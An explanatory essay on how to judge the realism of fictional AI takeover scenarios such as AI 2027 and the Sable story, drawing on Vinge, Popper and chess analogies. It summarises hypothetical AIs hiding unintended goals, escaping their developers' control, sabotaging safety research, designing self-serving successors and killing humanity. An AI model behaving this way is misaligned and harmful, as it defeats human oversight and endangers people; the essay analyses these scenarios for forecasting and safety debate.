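# How to judge the realism of concrete scenarios in which superhuman AI dominates the future

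## What a concrete AI scenario claims, and what "realistic" can mean

A concrete AI scenario is a story, usually with dates, about how artificial intelligence could develop over the coming years and what would follow. In the best-known examples, AI systems become far more capable than people and end up controlling the future. The writers are mostly AI researchers and forecasters who want readers to argue with these stories and plan around them, so it matters whether the stories are realistic.

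Anyone who writes a concrete scenario about superhuman AI faces a difficulty that science fiction writers met first. The novelist Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and once sent something similar to the magazine editor John Campbell. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account of the rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A character much cleverer than the author would make choices that the author could not have thought of. The article illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have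 predicted every move, though they knew it would try to win. This state of mind is called Vingean uncertainty, which means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure that it will reach its goal.

People dispute how far that carries over from chess to the world. Either way, a concrete scenario has to describe what the superior AI does, and any action it describes is one that a human thought of.

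A scenario is a story of one of the many ways events could unfold, with the events dated or in order. A forecast is a claim about the future with a probability attached, stated so that events can prove it wrong. "The governor has a 70% chance of re-election" is a forecast, and a chapter narrating the last week of the governor's campaign is a scenario. Superhuman AI is AI that is better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Writers usually call it superintelligence when the gap is large. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, not people, make the decisions that determine the future. A takeover may or may not involve deaths, and the AI systems may seize power or people may hand it to them.

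Four scenarios matter most for the question of realism. *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, is a year-by-year history of AI up to 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues 2025), published in April 2025, is much longer. It follows a fictional company's progress from clumsy AI assistants to superintelligence and takeover, and includes an alternative ending that turns out better. Later that year Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose second part tells how an AI named Sable causes human extinction. In the newest scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues 2026), published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

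These scenarios make different claims, so asking whether they are realistic means something different for each. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote of *AI 2027* that their "goal is predictive accuracy", while granting that it depicts one of many possible futures. They also attached numerical forecasts to it, in a side panel and in separate research supplements. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on their book's website, that the Sable story "isn't a prediction". *AI 2040* is subtitled *Plan A* because, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explain, it is a recommendation and not a prediction, though they find it "plausible enough to aim for".

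### Four things "realistic" can mean

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk research, that the team had wanted to make a scenario they believed was realistic. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether that meant the story was plausible, the most likely one, or their median outcome, and along which dimensions. Filan had good reason to ask, because calling a scenario "realistic" can make at least four different claims, and even in ordinary cases some can be true while others are false.

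Someone could write a detailed account today of next year's election for governor. In it, the governor leads by six points in the spring, stumbles in the second debate, loses the endorsement of the nurses' union, and wins by 1.4 points after a recount in two counties.

This account is possible, because neither the laws of nature nor the laws of the state rule it out. But being possible is a very weak merit, since very unlikely outcomes are possible too, such as both candidates withdrawing in October and a write-in candidate winning.

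A story is plausible when each step is possible and makes sense given what happened before. The recount story easily meets this standard, since candidates do stumble, unions do withdraw their support, and officials do recount close votes. The beekeeper's victory doesn't, unless the story adds a great deal more to lead up to it. We can judge a story plausible in this sense without knowing how likely it is.

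The account as a whole is improbable. Suppose it contains eight details, each with a 70% chance of coming true if the earlier ones have. The chance that all eight come true is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%, and 70% is far too generous for a detail such as the exact margin. Under the conjunction rule, a theorem of probability, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. The claim that "one of the two main candidates will win" is very probable, but it is of little use to anyone planning for the result.

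Finally, an account can be representative if it shows how things would go even though its details are wrong. Suppose the debate passes without incident and the union stays loyal, but the governor's early lead still disappears and the count goes on past midnight. Almost every sentence of the account would be false, but a campaign manager who had planned around it would still have hired the lawyers the campaign needed.

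Lifland's answer to Filan combined several of these senses. The team tried to write down what they thought most likely on the most important points, such as the date, whether the AI systems turn against their makers, and how far the government gets involved. They filled in smaller details that they knew were improbable. For example, they had to give their AI systems a definite goal, and Lifland recalled giving the one they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Filan took the realistic part of the story to be its overall shape, meaning roughly when superhuman AI arrives, how progress speeds up, and how many strange things happen along the way. Lifland broadly agreed.

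Plausibility and representativeness conflict over how many strange events a scenario should include. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. A writer who always picks the most likely course for the next month will never include one, but the chance of five years passing without one is only about 16% (0.97^60). The resulting future is much too calm, even though each month's choice was the most likely one. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably erred in this direction, but he saw a problem with correcting it, since any particular extraordinary event is very unlikely and critics would seize on it.

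Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Why did you pick this setup?*, another page on their book's website. They expect the real future to be full of messy, contingent details, each of which would strain belief in a story. They point out that most people in 1925 had never listened to a radio or driven a car, so an accurate description of social media, globalisation and obesity would have required overturning a listener's whole picture of the world. They therefore call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Plausible here means believable to a reader today. An event can make sense given its causes and still sound absurd to someone who does not know them. AI in Context also had today's audience in mind when it made a video version of the Sable story. It explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it changed parts of the plot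 to keep it closer to current AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares had given Sable abilities that existing models lack, such as reasoning in raw numerical vectors instead of words.

How to judge a story also depends on what it is meant to represent. For Lifland, that is the trajectory, including its timing and speed. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can foresee only the endpoint, because they believe many paths lead there. They concede that each choice they made in writing may look plausible by itself, but that a few such choices make the whole path very unlikely. They also sketch other openings for the same story, including one in which AI progress stalls for years and resumes only after a new breakthrough. If superhuman AI arrived in 2045, that would count heavily against the trajectory in *AI 2027* and hardly at all against the Sable story. But this also makes the Sable story harder to check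 as events unfold.

### Before and after AI exceeds people

Any story of this kind has two parts, before and after AI exceeds people, and the tests apply to them very differently. In the first part, the actors are companies, governments and voters. Firms raise money and build data centres, officials react late or early, and AI systems improve along trends that people already measure. This resembles ordinary forecasting, which has scores and track records. The people with the best measured records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, are called superforecasters, and Lifland leads the all-time rankings of one such programme, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Readers can also compare this part of a story with events as they happen. One convenient measure is the pace of progress, which is the speed of measured AI progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 is on schedule,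 and 0.5 is half as fast as in the scenario.

In the later part of a scenario, the actors whose decisions matter most are cleverer than the author, and Campbell's objection applies. There is also no track record, since nobody has ever forecast the behaviour of such actors and then watched what they did. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the task they set themselves in *AI 2027* as "an impossible task". They compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, but say that superhuman AI is an even larger departure from past cases. They still think it is worth attempting, just as it is worthwhile for the American military to game out a conflict over Taiwan.

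People can judge an uncertain case in two ways. Taking the outside view means judging it by how similar cases turned out, while taking the inside view means reasoning through its own causes and details. Someone forecasting the governor's race from the outside would look up how often sitting governors win re-election. From the inside, they would study this governor, this opponent and the state of the local economy. Sensible forecasters use both for elections. For superhuman AI, the outside view is hard to apply because it is unclear which cases are similar. Earlier technologies, earlier predictions of catastrophe, and occasions when a more capable group met a less capable one are all possible comparisons, and each suggests a different answer. The inside view offers plenty of material to reason about, but little to correct the reasoning when it goes wrong.

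The line between the two parts is not sharp. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, distinguishes several milestones near it. A company has reached the superhuman AI researcher milestone roughly when it would rather keep its automated researchers and dismiss all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the leading human experts at virtually every task. Humans can lose control at yet another time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes when an AI system gains some capability, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice (the point of no return), and when a takeover becomes visible. By 2030 in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, as Lifland describes it, people may still formally approve decisions over which they have very little power. A reader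 judging whether a takeover story has its date right therefore needs to know which of these events the date refers to.

Even then, a single year can mislead, because it could be either the modal or the median date. The modal date is the single most likely one, while the median date has half the probability before it and half after. They differ when an event could come a little earlier than expected or much later. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 49% over the decades after that. The modal year is 2027, but the median year is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. This forecaster could honestly write a story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027 while believing there is an 82% chance that it arrives in some other year or never.

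Something like this happened with *AI 2027*. Lifland recalled that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that this median had moved somewhat later by the time of publication. In November 2025 the authors added a note to clarify that 2027 had been their modal year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later.

A year after that note, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) placed the world near the end of the earlier part of such a story. They forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was METR's estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of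 the speed-up due to AI.

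## Two views of what can be foreseen about a more capable mind

Nearly everyone who writes about superhuman AI accepts that an author cannot know what a much cleverer actor would do, but they disagree about whether the author can still know how the story ends. Vernor Vinge thought that human foresight largely fails when it comes to such minds, and an older argument by the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre supports him. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the ending can be easy to foresee even when the steps are not. A reader who agrees with Vinge will therefore treat the last chapters of a takeover story as invention, while one who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares can disbelieve every event in those chapters and still believe the ending.

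### Vinge's limit to foresight

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The intelligence might be a computer, a large network that "wakes up", a person working through a very close interface with a machine, or a biologically improved human. He called the event the Singularity because he thought our models of the world would fail at that point.

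He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection solves problems slowly because it has to try out each solution in the world. People can imagine the results of an action without taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman intelligence would run such thought experiments much faster still, and might soon create a successor more capable than itself. Vinge expected the resulting world to differ from the human past as much as people differ from other animals.

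Vinge thought that writers of technically careful science fiction noticed the difficulty early because they tried to tell specific stories about what technology would do. They came to feel "an opaque wall across the future". Earlier writers could place the incomprehensible future millions of years away, but Vinge's generation found that careful extrapolation put it much closer, before people had built even an interplanetary civilisation. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" when describing the first month or two after the Singularity, and the one he chose was the rise of humankind.

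Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that differs in quality. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which would probably not produce a single human insight even if it ran at very high speed for a thousand dog-years. He thought that most speculation pictured the weak kind. That kind is easier to write about, since an author can portray a fast researcher by asking what an ordinary researcher would do with more time. This method does not work for strong superhumanity, where Vinge's limit applies most strongly.

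Even so, he made several predictions. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution and to surprise perhaps even the researchers who started it. He thought laws against it would fail because the competitive advantage is so large that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. He also thought that people could not keep a superhuman mind confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with limited access to data, by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time. Over some years of thinking, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to their release.

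Vinge inferred the escape from what the prisoner wanted and how great its advantage was, without saying what its advice would be. This inference is an exception to the limit his essay describes, and Yudkowsky and Soares later relied on the same kind of inference. The limit is stricter for what happens after the escape. Vinge considered human extinction, a golden age with immortality, and worlds too strange for our ideas of good and evil, but did not claim to know which would come. By the time of his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he was presenting the Singularity as one scenario among several, "the most likely of the non-disasters".

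### Why nobody can predict a new idea in detail

In 1957, Popper published a logical reason for something like the experience Vinge described writers having, though Popper was arguing against Marxism. His target was historicism, by which he meant the belief that scientific laws let us predict the course of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his argument. Human history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can scientifically predict their own future discoveries, because working out the content of a discovery today means making it today. The same holds for a whole society, so nobody can scientifically predict the parts of history that depend on future discoveries.

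In 1981, MacIntyre illustrated the middle step with an example he credited to Popper. Two people in the Stone Age are talking, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. To explain the prediction, the first speaker has to describe the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because describing it has already invented it.

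This applies only to a radically new concept. Jules Verne could write about flying machines before anyone had built a practical one because he already had the ideas of a bird and a machine and needed only to combine them. MacIntyre also distinguished a rationally grounded prediction from a lucky guess. He thought that nobody could have predicted, on good grounds, the theorem that Alan Turing proved in the 1930s, or therefore the later work on computers that depended on it.

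MacIntyre tried to strengthen the case with the logician Alonzo Church's result that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. He concluded that no program could predict which open statements mathematicians would prove in the next ten years. This does not follow, because a program could be right about many statements without being able to decide every one. His argument about the wheel is better and does not depend on Church's result.

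The wheel example rules out describing a radically new idea before anyone has had it, but not predicting that someone will have an idea, or roughly what the idea will be good for. According to *Popper and the Course of History*, an article in Mises Wire, people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The article also describes a gap in Popper's logic. He defined future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and that we lack now. By definition we lack it, but the definition does not show how much of it there will be. A professor could correctly tell a class that they will not know the answers to the questions they don't know the answers to, and the class might still get full marks. We have excellent grounds for expecting surprises, but they come from ordinary experience of a past full of surprises, not from logic.

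A scenario writer who accepts the argument can still rely on a good deal, and physical limits are the firmest part of it. MacIntyre observed that physicists can tell us a great deal about the future of nature, in thermodynamics for example, but nothing about the future of physics where it depends on new concepts. However clever an AI becomes, its computers will give off heat, its signals will not travel faster than light, and its factories will need energy and raw materials. These limits exclude some scenarios but leave an enormous range possible. The laws of physics already allowed aeroplanes in 1700, for example, but people did not know how to build one until 1903.

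Conditional predictions are also still possible. Popper thought that scientists typically predict what will happen if something else happens first. Astronomers can predict the next eclipse unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and their success gives us no "valid reason for expecting that we can predict revolutions". A scenario writer can still say that if a government cuts off a company's supply of chips, the company's next training run will be smaller. The writer can also rely on everyday regularities, such as that people keep to timetables, catch more colds in winter, and mostly repeat what they did the day before. These regularities support the early part of a scenario much better than the late part, since new ideas and new actors can overturn them.

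Popper warned that a trend, unlike a universal law, lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this line of thought to *AI 2027*. Its author holds that any attempt to specify the path of scientific advance is prophecy, however mathematical it looks, and that admitting a mistake about the timing would not fix it. The example of the wheel does not support so broad a claim. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast how fast AI would improve, and one can extrapolate the speed of computer chips for ten years without knowing any future chip design. The trend may break, which makes the forecast uncertain but not self-contradictory.

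MacIntyre had another reason for doubt, which is more relevant to a struggle between people and AI. Each side in a contest tries to mislead the other, and the side that does this better usually does well. He drew the odd conclusion that we can predict the losers of a conflict better than the winners. He also described a board game of the battle of Gettysburg that a moderately good player can win as the Confederates, although General Lee, a far better commander, lost. The player knows from the start which units will take part, where the battlefield ends, and how long everything will take, while Lee did not even know that this was going to be the battle. A scenario writer is in the player's position, having decided in advance who takes part and what matters, but most real conflicts have no such fixed limits while people are living through them.

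The physicist David Deutsch draws the most radical conclusion from Popper. According to *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a LessWrong forum post about one of his talks, he holds that science cannot predict anything that new ideas will affect. He thinks even probabilities have no valid use there, because we do not know the possible outcomes, and that people who try anyway will be biased towards predicting bad ones. The post questions how Deutsch could know the direction of the bias if the truth is unknowable. It also argues that you can know a good chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. A follower of Popper may object that a chess program only searches and never has a new idea. But human champions do have new ideas during games, and spectators still predict their victories.

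### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the example of Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human, which they discuss in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on their book's website. As with Deep Blue, anyone who could predict its moves would play as well as it does. If you guessed each move correctly 30% of the time, your chance of guessing all forty of its moves in a long game would be about one in 10²¹, but your chance of naming the winner would still be close to 100%.

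Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim about moves to situations too complicated for perfect play. Anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no opponent can be superhuman at it. A reader's comment on the article adds that you could in principle find Deep Blue's next move by working through its program by hand, given an enormous amount of time. The claim therefore concerns what a mind can foresee unaided and in practice. Developers can run an existing AI system and watch what it does, but someone writing a scenario about a system that does not exist yet cannot.

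Being unsure about a player's moves does not by itself make the result predictable. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to those probabilities, so it plays a bishop move you gave 5% about 5% of the time. At every turn you are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue, whereas you could win or lose against RandomBlue. Most of RandomBlue's moves look reasonable to you because you supplied the probabilities, but it occasionally makes one you rightly thought was bad, so it plays roughly at your level or below.

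The difference is clearest when a move surprises you. Say your opponent leaves a knight where you can take it, a move you had given a 2% chance. If RandomBlue did it, its random draw happened to pick a blunder, so you take the knight and expect to win sooner than before. If Deep Blue did it, you should worry. It rated this move above all the others, including the one you thought was best, so you have probably missed something and taking the knight is probably a mistake.

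This can seem paradoxical, since the moves of a chess game completely determine its result. But to calculate who is likely to win from the probability of each move, you would have to work out where every possible sequence of moves leads, which nobody can do. Your opinion that Deep Blue sees further than you do is therefore knowledge that your move probabilities don't contain. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about Stockfish, arguing that when a better player makes a move that surprises you, you learn something new about the consequences of the rules.

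In an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what one has to know for such a prediction to work. In his example, a friend is driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, and he would be just as confident if they had set out from another part of town. He is confident because he believes the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to manage the drive, and knows the city.

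The prediction holds only if the friend has the assumed goal, has enough skill to overcome whatever stands in the way, and can reach the goal from the starting point. It could fail because the friend secretly wants him to stay another day or is hopeless with directions. Even a perfect driver will not arrive if a flood has closed every road.

In chess, all of this needs almost no argument. The rules set each player's goal, ratings measure skill over thousands of games, and both sides start with equal pieces. Someone who applies the inference to AI has to argue for each part separately, and experiments can partly settle how well the comparison holds outside games.

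Yudkowsky and Soares need to show only that most of the goals a superhuman AI might have would end badly for people, and they do not claim to know which goal it would have. Arbital gives some support for this type of reasoning with the example of an alien machine that has superconducting cables running through it. We could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, and that somebody intelligent had designed them, without knowing what the machine was for. Many different purposes require energy, so we can be more confident about the means than about the end. Writers on AI call this idea instrumental convergence. It makes the exact goal less important, but we cannot infer from it how far an AI would go in gathering energy and materials, or whether it would leave any for us.

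Predictions of this kind are also coarse. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions, but as Yudkowsky points out, it is still informative because a vast number of other positions would prove it false. Similarly, the prediction that an AI would get what it wanted is compatible with countless histories, so it does not help a scenario writer choose among them.

### Options that are not on our list

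A beginner playing chess against Stockfish can list every legal move, even without knowing which is best, but nobody can list every possible action in the real world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold in our minds everything it might do. Greater intelligence is the classic cause, but a program that is worse than people overall may also be uncontainable because it searches among possibilities that people find hard to picture. Many anecdotes about AI systems doing surprising things are of this sort.

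The article also describes a strong form, in which the agent uses facts we do not have, so we would not recognise its plan as a good one even if we saw it. For example, somebody in the eleventh century would have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over the walls, but a drawing of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them because they lacked the facts that explain why it works.

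If superhuman AI is uncontainable in the strong sense, a takeover scenario limited to methods its author could think of leaves out the ones that matter most. An author who did think of one would find it hard to make anyone believe it. People who plan defences likewise can only block the methods they think of.

The eleventh-century air conditioner and the Stone Age wheel are similar examples. Both sides can accept everything said about them so far, but they draw opposite conclusions. Vinge and Popper argue that ideas we don't have yet make the future unpredictable. Yudkowsky and Soares think such ideas make the AI's success more predictable, because an agent with more options has more ways to reach its goal.

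Much depends on whether the unknown facts would only help the AI, and they might not. People might find some of them first, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. Other facts might reveal that the AI's goal is out of reach or not worth pursuing. Learning them might also change the AI itself. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and he doubted that a mind that had grown enough would have much fellow-feeling with its earlier self. If he was right, the idea of a single AI that keeps the same goal, as a chess player does throughout a game, may be one of the models we would have to discard.

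Defenders of the chess argument reply that an agent building its own successor cannot foresee exactly what the successor will do, just as we cannot foresee what the agent will do. The agent so has a strong motive to make sure that the successor shares its goals, and a very capable agent might well succeed. But this is an unproven hope about how such agents would work, and Arbital describes the mathematical theory of the problem as only slowly getting started. The examples of Vinge's prisoner and the chess program are convincing because the contest is short and the aim is obvious. The inference weakens as a scenario extends further into the future, so a prediction that people will lose control is safer than one about what the world will look like a century later.

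### The Sable story

Yudkowsky and Soares present their view as a story in the second part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional AI company runs its new model, Sable, at huge scale on unsolved problems in mathematics. During this work, Sable develops aims that nobody intended, and hides them. It then gets copies of itself running outside the company's control, and for a time it stays out of sight while gathering money, computing power and human helpers. Next it causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour, so they help build the machines Sable needs. Finally it makes itself far more intelligent, develops technology that doesn't need human workers, and uses the Earth's resources for its own ends, leaving no human survivors.

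The authors do not expect events to go like this. They compare the order of future breakthroughs to the exact weather a month from now, which nobody can forecast either. They wrote the story because some readers find a danger more real when they can picture one particular path to it, and because it ties together the abstract arguments from the first part of the book. They set it in the near future because a later date would have meant inventing many more developments, each of which would distract readers and might be wrong.

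Other openings would have suited Yudkowsky and Soares's story equally well. In one, researchers make a breakthrough in long-term memory or in learning from less data. In another, AI spreads gradually through the economy without a breakthrough. People patch each problem as it appears, and things go mostly well until an ordinary day when the AI systems, acting together, would be able to shut people out. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories would have been more convincing than one, but they lacked the time and space.

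They tried to get some of the same effect inside the single story. At various points they present several options for Sable, have it follow one, and call the choice arbitrary. This reflects their belief that many paths lead to the same end. It also fits the chess example, since a commentator explaining how Stockfish might win will show one line of play and mention that others would also work.

On this view, refuting one route does not refute the conclusion. If a virologist showed that the pandemic could not spread in the way the book describes, that would be a serious error in an ordinary forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Sable would have noticed the problem and done something else, just as Stockfish would not play a losing line even if a commentator recommended it. How strongly the other routes support the conclusion depends on how independent they are of one another.

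Some objections do apply to every route. None of the openings would lead to the ending if developers could reliably give AI systems the aims they intended, or if even a much cleverer AI could not get the physical means to overpower people. Yudkowsky and Soares more or less agree that these are the points to attack. They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well, and predict that it will make the AI either too weak or too easy to give the intended aims. They also say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, not on the details of their own story.

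That is a fair defence, but if mistakes in the details do not weaken the conclusion, getting the details right cannot do much to strengthen it. A reader who finishes the Sable story more worried has gained a clearer picture of the danger but little new evidence for it. Critics go further and argue that nothing could ever count against such a view. Yudkowsky's remarks about Kasparov partly answer this, since a prediction about the winner can turn out false. But a chess fan can check Kasparov's strength against hundreds of finished games, while the contest that Yudkowsky and Soares describe has never taken place. For now, a reader can test only the assumptions about the AI's aims, its abilities and what is within its reach.

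## The view that a carefully written future history can be realistic

Yudkowsky and Soares chose Sable's path more or less arbitrarily because they are confident only about the ending. Daniel Kokotajlo and his collaborators think the path itself can be realistic in a useful sense if people write down what happens next, in order and with dates, and let others criticize every step. They still expect much of it to turn out wrong. The method grew out of small writing workshops in 2021.

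### Drafting and criticism

The research group AI Impacts ran the workshops. In *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, Grace and Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to meet online for a day or two and write "vignettes", short future histories of the world that focus on AI. Participants then criticized whatever seemed implausible in one another's drafts. In one of the invitation's two sample criticisms, a reader asks whether the American government wouldn't do something at that point in the story. In the other, a reader asks why and how twenty nations promised not to build a certain kind of AI. Participants didn't need literary talent, or even realistic views about the future, since the idea was to write down whatever view they had and then improve it.

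According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), writers revise their vignettes in response to comments until objections about realism die down. The organisers mainly wanted to check whether abstract views have believable concrete versions, especially the views that AI could cause extinction and that some proposed plan would keep it safe. If nobody can write a story in which a safety plan works without a character behaving absurdly, that is a reason to doubt the plan. The organisers also hoped that a large collection would reduce bias in people's thinking by showing more of the possibilities. One reader of the invitation contributed a vignette without any takeover, in which AI produces such persuasive ideologies that ideologues fill the universities, chips get worse, and technology stagnates for many years.

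This procedure tests whether a story is plausible to a particular group of readers, so revision won't remove a mistake they all share. AI Impacts also acknowledged that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of stories, so nobody can estimate the chance of extinction by counting the vignettes that end in it.

Six weeks after the June workshop, Kokotajlo published the vignette he had written for it, *What 2026 Looks Like*. He wrote a history of 2022, then assumed it had all happened and wrote 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He worked forward because most authors choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events don't unfold toward a chosen ending. His standard for realism was that he knew of no similarly detailed path that seemed clearly more plausible to him.

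A very improbable story can meet this standard, as long as the alternatives are even less probable. The standard also depends on which alternatives the author has thought of. Kokotajlo admitted that at several points he found his own story implausible, could think of nothing better, and moved on. He expected the real world to diverge from it quickly, but he challenged anyone who later held this against him to produce a history of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair way to compare forecasters, but someone who thinks nobody can forecast in such detail has no reason to accept the challenge.

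### Making AI 2027

Kokotajlo meant to continue the story past 2026, but *Introducing AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025) explains that OpenAI hired him, which limited what he could say in public. Eli Lifland wrote the first draft of a successor in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and founded the AI Futures Project. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security part-time, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

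Kokotajlo and colleagues kept the earlier method of writing forward one period at a time. They describe repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next" until they reached an ending, without aiming for any particular one. Then they scrapped the draft and started again, many times.

For 2025 and 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues relied heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One important trend came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Kokotajlo's team reported that this length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since then.

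The forecast depends heavily on whether the doublings keep getting faster. If the next one takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, after which there is no limit on the length of the tasks. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the total is 80 months. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he expects some curve like this, because an AI that is better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of any length. But he called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the biggest limitations of the approach, and he relied partly on intuition. In the original model he gave steady doubling and accelerating doubling about 45% each.

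The team published this work and other research in supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of later progress, security, and the goals an AI might have. Lifland told Filan that they finished the computing forecast early and put it straight into the story. He said the forecasts of timelines and later progress came late, when moving the story's dates would have meant a great deal of rewriting, so they mostly explained the team's reasoning.

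The method gives the weakest support to the step that matters most to the ending, which is whether the AI would turn against its makers. The team had no numerical model for this and instead worked out at a whiteboard what the AI wanted at each stage and why. Lifland thought the overall answer, that the AI would have aims its makers didn't intend, probably reflected what most of the team had believed when they started. He said he was generally confused about how likely things were to go well, and wished somebody would forecast it properly.

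AI Futures Project also ran wargames, called tabletop exercises, in which eight to fourteen people spend four hours acting out the development of superhuman AI. According to its *About Us*, the players have included researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staffers and journalists. Each game begins in the scenario's April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that programs better than any person and China has stolen it. The organisers chose this date because it is the last point in the story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They think governments will consider extreme moves after that.

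The games support this judgement. Most of them end with superintelligence and all of them involve cyberattacks, but they otherwise differ widely, even though they start from the same point. In some, governments do nothing and the leading company takes charge. In others, China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The AI follows human intentions in some games and not in others. These results depend on what the players find believable, so they don't show how often such events would really happen. But they suggest that many stories about late 2027 would have seemed about as natural as the one the team published.

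Over a hundred people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts on AI governance and technical research. The acknowledgements include Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, independently forecast some of the key numbers.

But a long story is hard to correct. When Lifland wrote the first draft, OpenAI seemed to be ahead of its competitors, so the team put one fictional company well in front. As publication approached, they could see that the real competitors were catching up, but so much of the plot depended on a single leader that they kept it. They later addressed this in another branch, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals are only one month behind the leader.

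### The plot and its two endings

In outline, the story in *AI 2027* goes like this:

1. In 2025 and 2026, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and concentrates on AI that can speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI.
2. In early 2027, China steals OpenBrain's best model, and the race between the two countries tightens. OpenBrain then automates programming completely.
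3. Each generation of AI does more of the work of building the next. By September, a model named Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain's algorithms improve about fifty times faster than they would without AI.
4. Agent-4 has developed aims that nobody intended. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press.
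5. In October, with China two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives decides whether to keep using Agent-4.
6. In the Race ending, they vote six to four to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, and officials come to depend on the successor's advice and give it more and more authority.
7. The American and Chinese AI systems direct the construction of vast numbers of robots. They also arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves their own interests, and a single new AI replaces them both. In 2030, when it no longer needs human workers, this AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors.
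8. In the Slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four the other way. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and build models that reason in readable English, and the government gives OpenBrain most of its competitors' computing power. The result is a superintelligence that obeys the committee and strikes a deal with China's AI, which has unintended aims of its own. People stay in control, although a very small group holds enormous power.

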